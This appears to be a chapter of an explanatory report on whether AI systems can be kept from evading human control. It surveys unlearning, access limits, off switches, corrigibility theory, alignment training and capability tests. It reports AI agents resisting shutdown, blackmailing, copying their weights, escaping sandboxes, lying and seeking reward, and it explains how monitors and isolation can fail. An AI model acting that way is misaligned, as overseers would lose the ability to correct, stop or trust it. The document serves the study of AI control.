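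After 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen3.5's score was 42.8%, far below the 78.3% it reached after RMU alone. The comparison is less favourable than it looks because Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the model with the extra experts in place and deleted them afterwards, which also removed much of the hazardous knowledge that had come back. This procedure suits a developer who wants to keep improving a model before releasing it, but the result doesn't show what would happen if somebody fine-tuned the released version. Results also varied between models, and the biology score of one other model rose from 29.6% to 55% despite the method.

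Both teams point out that a developer can keep the complete model for trusted users, such as medical researchers, and release the reduced one to the public. This helps prevent misuse but is less helpful for control, because the complete model would probably stay inside the AI company, where an agent may also have access to the chips, the code and the next model's training.

### The case of Kimi K3.1 Pro

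In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot tried to limit a dangerous ability in Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model near the frontier. The model is a version of Kimi K3 with much more reinforcement learning (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*). Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that its ability to attack software rose steadily during this training, although nobody had set out to teach it. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training text and security tasks among the reinforcement-learning exercises. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming. The company planned to let anyone download the weights and did not want them to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow*, 2026).

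Moonshot used an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws to measure the effect of removing the material about hacking. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results. A version that kept the material solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version solved 81%, and the older K3 had solved 33.3%. The new training therefore added about 57 percentage points, and removing the material lowered the score by fewer than ten.

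The cuts look more useful judged by the failure rate, which doubled from 9.5% to 19%. This could matter in a long operation. If an attack took ten steps, each as hard as a task in the test, and a single failure ended it, the version without the cuts would succeed about 37% of the time and the released version about 12%. But real attackers can often try again after a failure, which would make the difference much smaller.

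Government tests also suggest that the released model is a strong hacker. In July, K3 scored 32.2% in a British and American assessment, while the leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The British government's AI Security Institute found that K3.1 Pro, with the cuts, matched an Anthropic model from June on three simulated networks (AISI, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*). Moonshot defends the release partly by arguing that stronger closed models had already been public for at least three months. This limit is relative to competitors' models, so it rises whenever they improve.

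Moonshot's result doesn't rule out filtering for large models. Moonshot started from K3, which was already pretrained, so the cuts could not remove what K3 had already learned. O'Brien and colleagues filtered everything from the beginning. They also tested whether models could recall facts, whereas Moonshot tested whether a model could solve problems with the source code in front of it. An able programmer can work out a good deal about a flaw from the code alone.

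### Which skills can developers separate?

The Kimi result supports the generality objection, which is that evading control takes the same skills as most useful work, including planning, programming and an understanding of people. To repair a payroll program, an agent must read unfamiliar code, guess where the fault is, test the guess and try another approach if it fails. It could look for a weakness in a monitoring program in the same way. A good tutor works out what a pupil has misunderstood, and the same skill would help a system predict what an overseer will miss. If the objection is right, developers can't remove a general-purpose agent's ability to evade control without also removing what makes it useful.

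A distinction drawn by O'Brien and colleagues helps show how widely the objection applies. Other researchers had filtered toxic text out of training data and found that the models were sometimes easier to prompt into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small share of documents, and fails for tendencies that require no precise knowledge. Planning is not a tendency, but it doesn't require precise knowledge either. A model can learn it from novels, bug reports and business plans, and no filter could remove all of those.

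Knowledge of particular safeguards is probably the part of evasion that is easiest to separate from a system's other abilities. It includes how a company's monitors work, where the company stores its model weights and which tests its evaluators use. Few documents contain this information, and an agent that repairs payroll software doesn't need it. Without it, a system would have to explore before it could evade anything, and people might notice. Filtering training data could also reduce evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, although a capable model might still recognise a test from oddities in the test itself.

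Hacking ability seems partly separable from general capability. Some of it consists of specialised techniques that a filter can catch, but judging by Moonshot's figures, a larger part seems to come with general programming skill. To copy itself to another machine, a system would need to move files, rent a server and install software, which are everyday tasks for an agent that manages computers. Persuasion and long-range planning are the hardest to separate, because they draw on almost everything a language model learns.

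The objection is much weaker against narrow systems. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins may outperform every biologist at that task and still be unable to write an e-mail. A firm could buy several such programs instead of one general agent, and for some work that would be enough. Systems that make predictions without pursuing goals are another possibility, though they limit what a system tries to do more than what it can do. But companies want general agents because these can take over whole jobs, including the parts nobody thought to specify, so Bostrom's worry that nobody would want a stunted system still applies.

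### Deciding what a system may reach

Limits on access avoid the generality objection because they leave the system's skills intact. Stix and colleagues propose that companies and governments consider three things before deploying a system.

The first is the deployment context, meaning the task and where the system performs it. A system that transcribes old documents for an army is far less dangerous than one that helps the army select targets, though both work in a military setting. Stix and colleagues treat a context as high-stakes if a malfunction there could do severe damage and spread before anyone had time to respond. They would rule out some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

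Affordances come next. These are the resources in a system's surroundings that it could use to affect the world, such as an internet connection or a machine that runs code. For each one, Stix and colleagues would ask whether the task requires it and what else the system could do with it. Permissions come last, and they determine what the system is authorized to do with its affordances.

A permission is a useful limit only if the computer enforces it. The coding system that wiped a production database had been told to change nothing, but its account evidently allowed changes. A read-only account would have prevented the accident, whether or not the system understood its instructions.

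Suppose a firm uses an agent to find flights for its staff. The agent needs a web browser, but a browser can also send messages and fill in forms, so the firm restricts it to a few airline sites. The agent doesn't need a payment card to find flights, so the firm doesn't give it one. These limits are sensible, but every employee has to book by hand, and after a few months the firm adds a card with a spending limit. Then it lets the agent read calendars and e-mail so that it can rebook a flight when a meeting moves. Each change saves time and seems harmless. By the end, the agent can read the firm's correspondence and spend its money without supervision.

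Stix and colleagues recommend reviewing such arrangements at set intervals and whenever the risk changes. In this example, a review would have to consider all the access accumulated so far, since no single change was alarming.

### Cutting the network connection

Network isolation is the simplest limit on access. In the strictest form, the computer isn't connected to any other network, and people carry information in and out. Looser forms allow connections to a short list of approved addresses. Isolation doesn't require knowing which skills are dangerous. It also supports filtering, because an isolated system can't look up what the filter removed.

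Isolating a system works only if the isolation is configured correctly. Ticong (2026), in *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*, describes how K3 reached an outside website from a test environment in August 2026, and how people disagreed about whether the environment had been set up properly. If a connection was left open by mistake, the incident shows more about the testers' preparations than about the model's skill. This is only mildly reassuring, because people will keep making such mistakes. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, reports that AI companies tightened their test environments after agents had broken out of several and reached real systems that summer.

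How much isolation limits a system's usefulness depends on its work. A system that searches for mathematical proofs loses little without the internet. A programming agent usually needs to download other people's software and read its documentation, and an offline copy of everything it might need soon goes out of date. A customer-service agent is useless if it can't reach customers. Developers can isolate a model completely while they test it, but most of the work they hope to sell it for requires a connection.

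### Keeping the weights in one place

All these access restrictions apply to a particular copy of a model. Anyone who obtains the weights can run another copy without the restrictions, so the restrictions depend on protecting the weights. Companies can encrypt the weights, let very few employees or programs read them, and limit how much data may leave the building.

A large model's weights would be slow to copy out of a data centre that capped outgoing data. Maier gives K3's size as 2.8 trillion weights, which is 2.8 terabytes at one byte per weight. If the data centre could send out no more than one gigabyte a day, a complete copy would take more than seven years to leave. This limit would hold however capable the system was, as long as the cap worked and nobody carried a copy out on a disk.

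A cap that low is practical for a model that only a few researchers use, but impossible for a popular product. A service that writes 100 billion words a day sends out roughly 600 gigabytes of text, so in less than five days it sends as much data as the whole weights file contains. The company could still check what kind of data it was sending, but it could no longer rely on a size limit alone to keep the weights from getting out. Serving customers quickly around the world also means storing the weights in more data centres, which gives the company more places to protect.

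A company that publishes a model's weights gives up this protection. Once others have downloaded the model, nobody can recall it or control which tools and permissions they give it. Only limits built into the model still apply, so the durability of filtering and unlearning is especially important for models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Switching off the hardware

An AI system needs working chips, so people who control the chips can stop it without its cooperation. They can cut the power to a data centre or build a limit into the chips themselves. The proposals by Dalrymple and colleagues include chips with a remote off switch and chips that stop working unless somebody renews a licence.

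These two designs fail in different ways. With an off switch, the system keeps running until a person notices a problem and acts, the weakness Wiener pointed out. With an expiring licence, the system stops unless a person renews it, so inattention leads to a shutdown, but so does a lost key or a fault in the licensing service. A shutdown would inconvenience a firm that uses AI to draft letters, but it could endanger patients in a hospital that uses AI to monitor them. The hospital would want a long licence, a backup system or an exemption. A long licence leaves more time for something to go wrong, and an exemption removes the limit where people depend on the system most.

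Switching off a data centre may also stop many services besides the AI system. Stix and colleagues note that people might have to shut down or replace critical servers to stop a system that had got out of control. The more services run on those servers, the longer the people in charge are likely to hesitate. An off switch affects only the chips it is connected to, so it would not stop a copy of the model on somebody else's machines. Hardware shutdown therefore relies on protecting the model's weights.

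### When the job requires the access

Under the principle of least privilege, security engineers grant a system only the access its task requires. This helps prevent carelessness, but it doesn't cap access, because a bigger task justifies more. An agent that summarises reports needs to read a folder, while one that maintains a company's software needs to change programs that other people rely on. An agent that does AI research may need to read the weights, run code on thousands of chips and alter how the next model learns. If its job includes repairing the monitors, least privilege allows it to change them.

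A company can split the work so that no single agent holds all of this access. One agent might propose a change to a monitor, while a person who understands the monitor decides whether to install it. The off switch and the licence keys can stay out of reach of every agent, since hardly any job requires them. Dividing access this way keeps part of the limit in place but slows the work. A reviewer can study three proposed changes a day, but if the agent proposes three thousand, the company must either leave most of them waiting or approve them without much scrutiny. Waiting would make it slower than a competitor that has dropped the review.

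## Can a system be built that does not try to evade control?

Limits on access weaken as a system is given more to do, so developers also want a system that would leave its off switch alone even if it could disable it. This limit on motives is hard to set because a system can resist shutdown without being programmed to, just by pursuing an ordinary goal well. Researchers have tried to build systems that have no goals, to design agents that gain nothing by staying on, and to train good conduct into the models that companies already sell.

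### Why an agent might resist shutdown

An agent that plans a warehouse's deliveries might rank its options only by how many parcels go out that day. It expects to send out 40 by noon and another 60 by evening if it stays on, but there is an even chance that the manager will switch it off at noon. Leaving the switch alone gives an average of 70 parcels. If the agent instead spent part of the morning interfering with the switch, it would send out five fewer parcels by noon but cut the chance of a shutdown to one in ten, which raises the average to 89. An agent that picks the option with the higher average will interfere with the switch, even if it fears nothing and doesn't dislike the manager.

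Almost any goal could give a system a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't do much to achieve the goal while off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. Instrumental convergence is the more general hypothesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones. Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) lists several besides self-preservation, including acquiring resources and protecting one's goals against change. Protecting goals can interfere with control, because correcting a system often means changing its goals. If the manager retrains the warehouse agent to save fuel, fewer parcels may go out, so the retraining is a loss by the agent's present ranking.

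This argument depends on incentives, which can be weak. If interfering with the switch lost the warehouse agent more than 24 parcels, it would do better to leave the switch alone. An agent whose task ends in a minute gains little by staying on for an hour. It is also not obvious that current language models rank all outcomes by a single number. But *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways such models could become self-preserving anyway. Reinforcement learning rewards them for reaching goals, and pretraining teaches them to imitate people, who mostly try to stay alive.

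Events in 2026 gave the hypothesis some support. Bengio writes in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that agents in that year's incidents coordinated towards goals nobody had specified. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate one incident involving a large group of OpenAI's agents, said the agents had worked hard to get better internet access because it might be useful to the group in general. Their instructions did not include this. However, the agents were working on tasks they could not complete legitimately, so the incident is weaker evidence about how agents behave on ordinary work.

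### A system that only predicts

Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI system is at risk of evading human control only if it combines intelligence, the ability to act on the world, and goal-directedness, which they define as preferring one outcome to another. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A program that learns only to report accurate probabilities for what a photograph shows is not goal-directed, but it would become so if its programmers gave one of the possible answers twice the weight of the others.

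Scientist AI is a proposed system designed to be intelligent but have no goals, and to do almost nothing except answer questions with probabilities. It has two parts. The world model generates theories that explain the data and gives more weight to those that are simple and fit well. The inference machine uses the weighted theories to estimate the probability that a given answer to a question is true.

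If infections rise on a hospital ward, the world model might assign a 60% probability to a contaminated tap and spread the other 40% over alternatives such as a new strain of bacteria. A doctor then asks how likely infections are to fall if the hospital replaces the tap. If the chance is 90% when the tap is the cause and 20% otherwise, the inference machine should return 62% (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2). It then stops, and the system keeps no memory of the question. People decide whether to replace the tap. Most real questions involve far too many theories to list, so a neural network has to approximate the sum.

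The design also changes what the system learns from text. An ordinary language model learns to continue what people write, including their lies and pleas for mercy. Scientist AI would store most text as a record of who wrote what, and would infer how likely the statements are to be true. It could then model how people lie without imitating them. For example, if the hospital's website said that its water is clean, Scientist AI would have to estimate how likely that is, taking into account why a hospital might write it.

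Each question has a single correct probability, given the data and the starting assumptions, so extra computing power should bring the system's answers closer to it. Bengio and colleagues think this would make the system safer as its computing power grew. They cite evidence that current models, by contrast, become more prone to deception as developers train them with more computing power.

### Could a predictor have an agenda?

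A prediction can change what it predicts. If a trusted system announces that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the failure. If it announces that the bank is sound, the bank may survive. Either prediction would then be accurate, so a system that tried only to be accurate would still in effect be choosing the bank's future. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking for the probability in an imagined world where nobody ever reads the answer. This removes the influence, but it doesn't tell a regulator what will happen after the announcement.

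The training might also produce a predictor with a hidden goal. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) addresses this risk. It gives the most detailed safety argument so far from LawZero, the Montreal non-profit that Bengio founded to build Scientist AI. The main requirement is that training never rewards a predictor for what happens after someone uses its predictions. The predictor learns from a fixed set of data, and the developers may not even choose between two saved versions by checking which one had better results in the world. A predictor would therefore gain nothing during training by steering events.

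They turn this into a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

The possible predictors, as they would occur before training, can be grouped by how well they meet the training objective. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and *C* is the most by which training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million. These figures are only illustrative, as nobody has measured *R* or *C*.

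The argument for a small *R* is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors, with the predictor consistently understating the danger in just the cases that matter, and few possible predictors do this by chance. The argument for a small *C* is that training gives no signal favouring those few. Both arguments are plausible, but the conclusion depends heavily on a small *R*. An accurate predictor has to model schemers and planners in detail, and it is still unclear how rare systematic understatement is among predictors that can do this.

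The proof also doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes, hostile queries or agents that somebody builds on top of the predictor. It assumes a program that sorts text into facts and reports of what people claimed, but the paper gives only requirements for that program, not a finished algorithm. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) therefore describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions and falls short of an absolute guarantee.

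### Using the predictor to check agents

Since companies will probably build agents anyway, Bengio and colleagues also want to use Scientist AI as a guardrail that checks each action before an agent takes it. Say the warehouse agent proposes to delete last month's activity logs to free storage, and one of its rules is not to interfere with oversight. The guardrail first considers different readings of the rule, since deleting old logs could count as housekeeping or as destroying evidence. It then estimates the probability that the deletion breaks the rule on at least one plausible reading. If the estimate is 30% and the firm tolerates 1%, the guardrail blocks the deletion.

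Bengio and colleagues require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, so that the agent cannot outwit it. The guardrail must therefore keep up with frontier models. LawZero started in 2025 with $40 million from donors, and according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026) it plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Introducing an April 2026 interview with Bengio, Rob Wiblin cites critics who think Scientist AI may come too late to matter, because frontier models are advancing so fast and cost so much to match. In the short term, Bengio and colleagues would adapt an existing language model as a guardrail. That is much quicker, but such a model has learned by imitating people, which the full design tries to avoid.

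### Why tools may become agents

The writer Gwern Branwen had already argued against the idea behind such systems in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool AI computes and advises, while people approve and carry out every action. Branwen argues that tools will lose to agents, which are worth more economically because nobody has to wait for a person to approve each step. Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because they can choose which data to collect, which experiment to run and when to stop thinking about a problem, instead of relying on whatever their operators give them.

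Turning a predictor into an agent is also easy. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could ask Scientist AI what an agent would do next to reach some goal, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. By repeating these steps, the user supplies the goal and the memory that the designers left out. The system might even recommend being made into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* points out that if somebody asks a tool for the most effective plan within their resources, the tool is one of those resources, and the best plan may be to let it act.

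One answer is that prediction and action can be separate specialities. Language models learn most of what they know by predicting a fixed body of text, and a thin layer of agency can draw on this knowledge. But the recent trend supports Branwen's argument. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, owes much of its advantage over the earlier K3 to additional reinforcement learning. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that companies are deliberately making their systems more agentic because customers want it.

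Branwen's argument leaves open that a safe predictor is possible, and a hospital or a research institute could be satisfied with one. But the argument shows that a safe predictor would not stop other people from building agents, so its value for control depends heavily on whether it works as a guardrail. In the April interview, Bengio went further and said that the same honest predictor could become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees, but the proof published in July doesn't extend to such agents.

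### Making an agent indifferent to its off switch

If companies are going to build agents, perhaps they can build ones that accept shutdown. *Corrigibility* (2015), by Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, gives the standard form of the problem. They wanted an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, doesn't prevent or cause the button press, ensures that any new systems it builds will also shut down, and otherwise does its job well. Some of these conditions are easy to satisfy. An agent rewarded for shutting down will shut down, but it may also press the button itself or provoke somebody into pressing it.

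Utility indifference, an idea from the researcher Stuart Armstrong, is meant to make the agent value the two outcomes equally. When someone presses the shutdown button, the agent receives a bonus equal to the score it could have expected without the press minus the score it can expect with it. The warehouse agent expects 100 parcels if it runs all day and 40 if it stops at noon, so the bonus for a noon shutdown is 60. It now scores 100 either way. Interfering with the button would lose the agent five parcels and gain it nothing, so it leaves the button alone.

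The agent is also indifferent to whether the switch works. If the cable comes loose and reconnecting it would mean getting one fewer parcel out, the agent won't reconnect it. If unplugging the switch would free a socket to charge another scanner and get one more parcel out, the agent will unplug it, since 101 is more than 100. It has no reason to prepare for a shutdown either. Suppose that parking the vans safely beforehand would raise the value of a shutdown from 40 to 45. The bonus would fall from 60 to 55, and the agent would be no better off. Soares and colleagues found that an indifferent agent may also build new systems that ignore the shutdown button. They concluded that none of the proposals they studied met all their conditions.

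### The off-switch game

Another approach is to give the agent a reason to keep its off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) models a robot that is trying to do what a human wants but isn't sure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth zero), or propose the action and let the human veto it.

Suppose the robot's action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot waits for the human to decide, a human who never makes a mistake will allow the action when it is good and veto it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot does better by leaving its off switch working, because it learns from a veto that the action is bad.

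Real people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong decision 40% of the time, a good action goes ahead 60% of the time, which adds 0.6 × 0.6 × 10 = 3.6 to the value of waiting. A bad action goes ahead 40% of the time, which subtracts 0.4 × 0.4 × 10 = 1.6. Waiting is then worth 2, the same as acting at once. If the human were any less reliable, the robot would do better to ignore the switch.

With these payoffs, the robot should wait only if the human's error rate is lower than the robot's own chance of being wrong about the action. A robot that is 99% sure of its judgement should therefore wait only for a human who errs less than 1% of the time. The robot will usually become surer as it learns, while the human's error rate stays much the same, so the incentive to accept a veto disappears as the robot becomes most capable. This would be fine if the robot's confidence were justified, but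 Ryan Carey showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that a programmer's mistake in how the robot represents human wishes can also remove the incentive, so the robot may ignore a human's correction when it is certain but wrong.

### Agents with no preference about how long they run

In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley investigates why these designs keep failing. He proves three theorems about agents whose preferences meet conditions that look innocuous. Such agents will often try to get the button pressed or keep it from being pressed, even when they must give up something they value to do so. The more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to influence the button. If the warehouse agent counted each afternoon parcel as only a tenth of a morning one, it would leave the switch alone, because doing so would be worth 43 and interfering would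 be worth 40.4. But an agent that cares so little about the afternoon is a poor planner.

The theorems are useful because they identify which condition to give up. Thornley gives up completeness, which requires an agent to either prefer one of any two options or be exactly indifferent between them. People often violate it. Someone who can't decide between two careers usually still can't decide if one pays an extra ten dollars a year. If they had been exactly indifferent, the extra ten dollars would have made them prefer that career.

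Thornley wants agents to lack a preference in this way between any two runs of different lengths, while keeping ordinary preferences between runs of the same length. Plain indifference would not work. If the warehouse agent were indifferent between a noon shutdown with 40 parcels and a full day with 90, and also between that shutdown and a full day with 100, it would have to be indifferent between 90 and 100, and so would no longer care about parcels. An agent with gaps in its preferences can still prefer 100 to 90.

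In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley proves that this pattern, together with some further conditions, produces an agent that ignores how likely each length is. Such an agent compares its options one length at a time. If it leaves the switch alone, it delivers 40 parcels on a short day and 100 on a long one, compared with 35 and 95 if it interferes. Interfering is worse on both kinds of day, and the agent gives no weight to the lower chance of a shutdown.

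*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) tested a way of training such agents. The agents moved around small grids and collected coins. Each run ended after a fixed number of moves unless the agent reached a square that postponed the end. The researchers had each agent play the same grid many times and reduced its reward whenever it chose a run length it had already chosen often. The agents learned to choose between short and long runs more or less at random and to collect valuable coins in both. Agents trained with an ordinary reward also collected coins well, but settled on one run length.

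This is the most promising of the formal proposals, but it has gaps. It discourages the agent from interfering with its off switch only if interfering makes it do worse at its task. If disabling the switch improved deliveries on both short and long days, the agent would disable it. The agent also has no reason to avoid an accident that would end its run, unless its designers manage to separate accidents from deliberate shutdowns. The proposal is mainly about shutdown, so an agent that has no preference about being shut down at noon may still resist having its goals changed. Finally, choosing evenly between run lengths on a small grid is much simpler than having no preference about shutdown in an office, where nobody has listed the possible lengths.

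### Training good conduct into existing models

AI companies mostly rely on a less formal method. They train a model to behave well and then test whether it does. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) reports what Anthropic learned from doing this with its Claude models. The researchers used fictional scenarios that tempt a model to do wrong. In one, an agent that handles a firm's e-mail learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair, so it could resort to blackmail. The others give the model a chance to sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime.

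Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar scenarios, but its average rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons, and training on these lowered the rate to about 3%. Training on nearly three times as much of this material lowered it to about 1%.

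A very different set of examples, less than a twentieth of the size, produced the same improvement. In these, the AI faces no temptation. It advises a user who has an ethical problem, such as a goal that would be easier to reach by getting round oversight. Before this training, Claude Sonnet 4 itself had reviewed and rewritten each answer to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. Without this rewriting, the rate was 19%. Training on the advice also improved the model's results on a broader audit more than training on the tempting scenarios did.

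Kutasov and colleagues think that a model falls back on its pretraining when its safety training doesn't cover a situation. The pretraining text includes a lot of science fiction about AI systems that turn against people. Consistent with this, Claude behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a different name. So they also trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories of AI systems behaving admirably. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories was written around blackmail. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that such documents can even determine what a model learns from later training. Two models that received identical alignment training ended up with different values because they had first been trained on different documents.

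These results are encouraging because training on a few million words of advice to troubled users changed how a model acted as an agent, which suggests that it learned something more general than a list of forbidden acts. But Kutasov and colleagues also describe how this kind of work can mislead. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did train on the tempting scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, yet it misbehaved much more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. Training on those scenarios had made the test much less useful as a measure of how the model would behave elsewhere.

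### Where the training fails to carry over

Other work from 2026 is less reassuring. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside the models, wrote in the team's December priorities update that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character had often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. *Teaching Claude Why* also found that some kinds of training carry over and others don't, but Anthropic needed many experiments to tell them apart and could only check the situations it had thought of.

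Whether a model takes a harmful action can depend even on the format of its answer. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) describes a scenario in which a model has the goal of avoiding ten minutes offline and could pursue it by sending confidential model weights to an outsider. When the model had to pick from fixed options, it was almost certain to refuse. With the same conflict, it took the harmful action in every sample when it answered in words or by using a tool. A developer who had tested only the fixed options would have wrongly concluded that the model would also refuse when acting as an agent.

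Reinforcement learning can also train a model to seek high scores from its grader. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from successive stages of one training run, taught each version that its grader would reward one action while its users or developers wanted another, and observed which it chose. Later versions more often chose the action they had been taught the grader would reward. Because the run included no safety training, the result doesn't show how a finished product behaves, but it indicates that the rest of the training pushes a model toward reward-seeking.

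A model that seeks reward complicates control because it will accept correction as long as the grader rewards this, and it will look well behaved in any test that resembles grading. A model might also behave well in tests as a deliberate strategy, which is a separate worry. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents survived further reinforcement learning, but that training used exercises chosen to make the model harmless. They don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in exercises that reward cheating.

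*Broadening the training set for alignment*, a forum post, suggests training models directly on decisions about whether to evade human control and what to do with power if the chance arises. At present, a model may first face such a decision when it is real. The post also warns that such training could backfire if it amounts to lying to a highly intelligent system, which might realize the lessons are false and discount them.

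### Is a bound on motives a bound on capacity?

Strictly, building a system that does not try to evade control lowers only its propensity to evade, not its capacity. Anyone who obtains the weights may be able to retrain the system's motives, and would then have a system with all its original capacity. But a good motive has an advantage over a limit on access because it stays with the system even where nobody has set up safeguards.

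Motives learned from examples will probably be slightly wrong, and researchers disagree about how much this matters. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued in 2017 that small errors are tolerable in a corrigible system, because a system that is roughly willing to accept correction will help people find its remaining faults and so should get better over time. This is persuasive for faults in how the system does its job, but less so for faults in its willingness to accept correction, since those would stop people from correcting anything.

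Even a low error rate in tests can lead to regular escape attempts at scale. If a company's agents carry out a million tasks a day, one task in 100,000 offers a real opportunity to escape oversight, and the agents take 1% of these opportunities, they will make an average of one attempt every ten days. All the copies share the same weights, so a situation that leads one to make an attempt may lead many to do the same.

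How closely the warehouse agent's motives must match the intended ones depends on how many parcels it would give up by interfering with its switch. Suppose training was meant to produce Thornley's kind of agent but left a small share of the ordinary ranking, which favours staying on. If interfering means giving up five parcels, the agent still leaves the switch alone unless the ordinary ranking makes up more than about 21% of the mixture. If it means giving up only a tenth of a parcel, a share of 0.5% is enough to make the agent interfere. Safeguards increase what an agent gives up by interfering, but growing ability reduces it, so developers would have to get a system's motives more exactly right as it became easier for the system to evade control.

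## How far has the capacity to evade control developed?

Until early 2026, nearly all the evidence about AI systems' capacity to evade control came from laboratory tests. Since then, outside researchers have examined the models that AI companies use internally, and agents under test have broken into another company's computers. The most thorough assessment so far concluded that agents could plausibly have run for a while without permission but could not have survived a determined effort to remove them. It covers models from the spring of 2026, and the companies have since built stronger ones.

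### Laboratory tests up to early 2026

The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, by Bengio and colleagues, lists abilities relevant to loss of control, including planning, deception, theory of mind (working out what people believe and intend) and oversight evasion (getting round monitors or disabling them). It concluded that models showed early signs of such abilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control.

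AI systems have shown some signs of the capacity to evade control. One game-playing system failed to answer another player, then claimed it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. In another study, researchers presented files to a model as its own code and weights, and the model copied them to new servers. But models that behaved in these ways usually made basic mistakes or got caught. Agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, but tended to lose track of longer ones. To escape control for good, a system would have to combine several abilities over a long period in the real world, which Bengio and colleagues judged to be beyond current systems. They also noted that the length of task agents can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so judgements about current systems go out of date quickly.

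The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), includes test results on self-replication. AISI divides self-replication into four stages: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto the new machines, and remaining there. The tasks include passing a financial service's identity checks and buying time on a cloud computer, with simulated services wherever possible. Across 11 of these tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power and struggled with the later stages.

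An agent with a 60% chance of success at each of the four stages of replication, and one try at each, would get through all four about 13% of the time, and it would also have to avoid notice. As AISI explains, a model that can't do the component tasks probably can't replicate itself, but a model that can do them all may still fail at the whole. Low scores were therefore good evidence of safety, but the tests have become less informative as scores have risen. AISI had seen no model try to copy itself unprompted.

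A later test came closer to the whole task. In May 2026 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 broke into test computers and set up a working copy of a model there in 81% of attempts. An older open model from Alibaba succeeded in 6% to 19% of attempts. The test computers had familiar kinds of security flaws, so these figures don't show how often an agent would succeed against a well-defended network.

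### What agents inside AI companies could do in spring 2026

Between February 16 and March 16, 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using inside their own companies. METR had much better access than most researchers. Each company gave it access to its most capable internal models, the models' unedited written reasoning, and private information about how the company used and monitored them. METR published the results in May as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

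The assessment covered whether agents could start a rogue deployment, a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, and how robust they could make it. If an agent doing research for a company started ten extra copies of itself on spare chips, that would be a small rogue deployment. It would be robust only if it kept running after engineers noticed the extra load, investigated it and tried to shut it down.

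METR divided the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Means are the harmful actions agents can take, motive is whether they might attempt them, and opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed against the company's safeguards. Means and opportunity together make up the capacity to evade control, and motive corresponds to propensity.

To judge whether AI agents had the means to evade control, METR used six sets of standard tests, eight open-ended challenges and what the companies told it about their own use of agents. The agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. In one test, they recreated complex programs without seeing the original code. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent's actions, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). A hidden deployment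 would depend most on those skills.

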